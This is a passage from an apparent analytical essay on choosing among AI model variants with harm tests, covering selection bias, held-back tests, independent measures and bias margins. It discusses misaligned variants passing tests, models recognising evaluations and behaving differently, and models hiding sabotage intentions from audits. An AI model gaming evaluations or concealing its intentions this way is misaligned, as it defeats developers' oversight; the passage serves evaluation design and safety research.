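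One reply is that real candidates are not independent. Variants A to F share most of their training, so if one is misaligned, the others probably are too. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all six are aligned and a 90% chance that all six are misaligned. If the test errs independently on each variant, there is still a 47% chance that at least one misaligned variant passes when all six are misaligned. If a developer releases a variant because it passed, there is then only about a 19% chance that it is aligned. If five variants fail and the sixth passes, the sixth is almost certainly misaligned, so a developer that ignores the failures will greatly overestimate the chance that the sixth is aligned.

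Another reply is that developers don't choose training methods at random. They see which variants scored well, adjust the training and try again, so each round is a mild form of training against the test. Those who favour selection accept this but expect it to do much less damage than direct training, just as overfitting to a validation set usually does less damage than training on it. The prompt-rewriting loops described earlier suggest that the damage can still be large when a small test guides many rounds. Mowshowitz similarly argues, about Anthropic's tests, that a company that knows what it will measure is likely to steer its work towards that measure. According to Mowshowitz, this concern also appears in the review of the risk report written by Claude, Anthropic's model.

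A further reply is that training on a test is sometimes worth it. In terms of odds,

odds of alignment after passing = odds before × (pass rate if aligned / pass rate if misaligned).

Training on the test usually lowers the ratio in brackets, but it may also make aligned models more common. If it raised their share from 10% to 60% and made the test useless, a released model would have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% under selection. If it raised the share only to 30%, selection would be better. Training may help most early on, before a model's values have settled. It also saves money compared with selection, because only 18% of models pass in the first example, so a developer would need five or six training runs on average to get one that passes.

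The arguments are compatible. Training on some measures of good behaviour can be sensible if the developer keeps others out of both training and selection. But a developer with six closely related variants should expect selection to improve its odds much less than the 50% figure suggests. If several variants fail a test, the developer should question the training method they share.

### Tests held back from selection

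A held-back test measures harm in a different way from the first test, and the developer doesn't use it to train, select or order the variants. Fresh prompts from the first test repeat its bias, because the grader and the kinds of request stay the same. In the example with ten equally harmful variants, the winner scored 1.4% on fresh prompts, though its true rate was 2%. On a held-back test whose biases averaged zero and were unrelated to those of the first test, it would score 2% on average.

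The protection weakens with use, because if a variant fails and the developer adjusts the training until a later version passes, the test has become part of selection. Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to the eight pathways to catastrophe in Anthropic's risk report. Answers to all eight are good evidence about unlisted dangers only if the company did not prepare them with the list in mind.

Held-back harm tests work best when the developer sets a limit on harm. The developer can require a variant to meet the limit on both the original test and the held-back one, using the larger of the two p-values as in Pareto Testing, and can decide beforehand what to do if no variant passes. If the developer instead scores variants by a weighted sum of capability and harm, it would have to add the held-back result to the score and choose again, and the test would then no longer be held back for later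 decisions.

### Independent measures

A developer can also compare measures that are unlikely to share a bias, such as harm tests, readings of a model's internal activations, outside testing and reports from monitored pilot use. Pilot use is valuable because the requests are real, though it will rarely reveal severe harms. Outside testers help more if they can see what the developer sees. For Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), METR and an internal stress-testing team received the text the company redacted from the public version.

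Harm tests also need to be tested. Anthropic has checked whether its auditing methods can catch models that it trained to openly sabotage the company. This kind of check estimates how often an audit detects a bad model, although a model that hid its intentions would be harder to catch. Anthropic has also made the scenarios in Petri, its automated auditing tool, more realistic so that models are less likely to recognize them as tests. For a harm test, a developer could run matched prompts with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, and compare how much each variant's harm rate changes. A variant whose harm rate changes a lot deserves less trust than its score alone would justify.

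These measures are a reason to show decision makers the front. If variant E looks acceptable on the main test but bad in pilot use, a chart of both results shows the conflict, while a weighted sum would hide it. Decision makers who see the chart can ask why the results disagree before deciding which to believe.

### A margin for bias

When some bias remains, the developer can tighten the harm limit to allow for it, much as Anthropic widened the safety margin on Fable's classifiers. If true harm could be up to g times the measured rate, a 2% limit on true harm requires a limit of 2% ÷ g on measured harm. The table uses the earlier results of the ordered test on fresh prompts.

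| True harm could exceed measured harm by a factor of | Measured limit | Variant released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 2% | C |
| 1.25 | 1.6% | B |
| 1.5 | 1.33% | A |
| 2 | 1% | None |

Allowing for a factor of 1.5 means giving up eight points of capability, so a developer has good reason to gather evidence that the factor is smaller. It should set g before it sees the fresh results, using relabelled responses, held-back tests from earlier releases and comparisons between test scores and real use. There may be too little evidence to choose any number for rare, severe harms. Anthropic made a cruder adjustment in its August risk report, where it assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

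A margin of this kind suits a harm limit because it guards against the largest plausible bias. A weighted sum needs the expected bias instead, and it is less sensitive to a factor that all variants share. Raising every harm rate by half has the same effect as raising the exchange rate from 3 to 4.5, and C is the best choice at both exchange rates. If evaluation awareness differs between variants, a single factor is too strict for A and too lenient for F. The developer should then estimate a separate factor for each finalist and give the widest margin to the variant whose behaviour changes most when it recognises a test.
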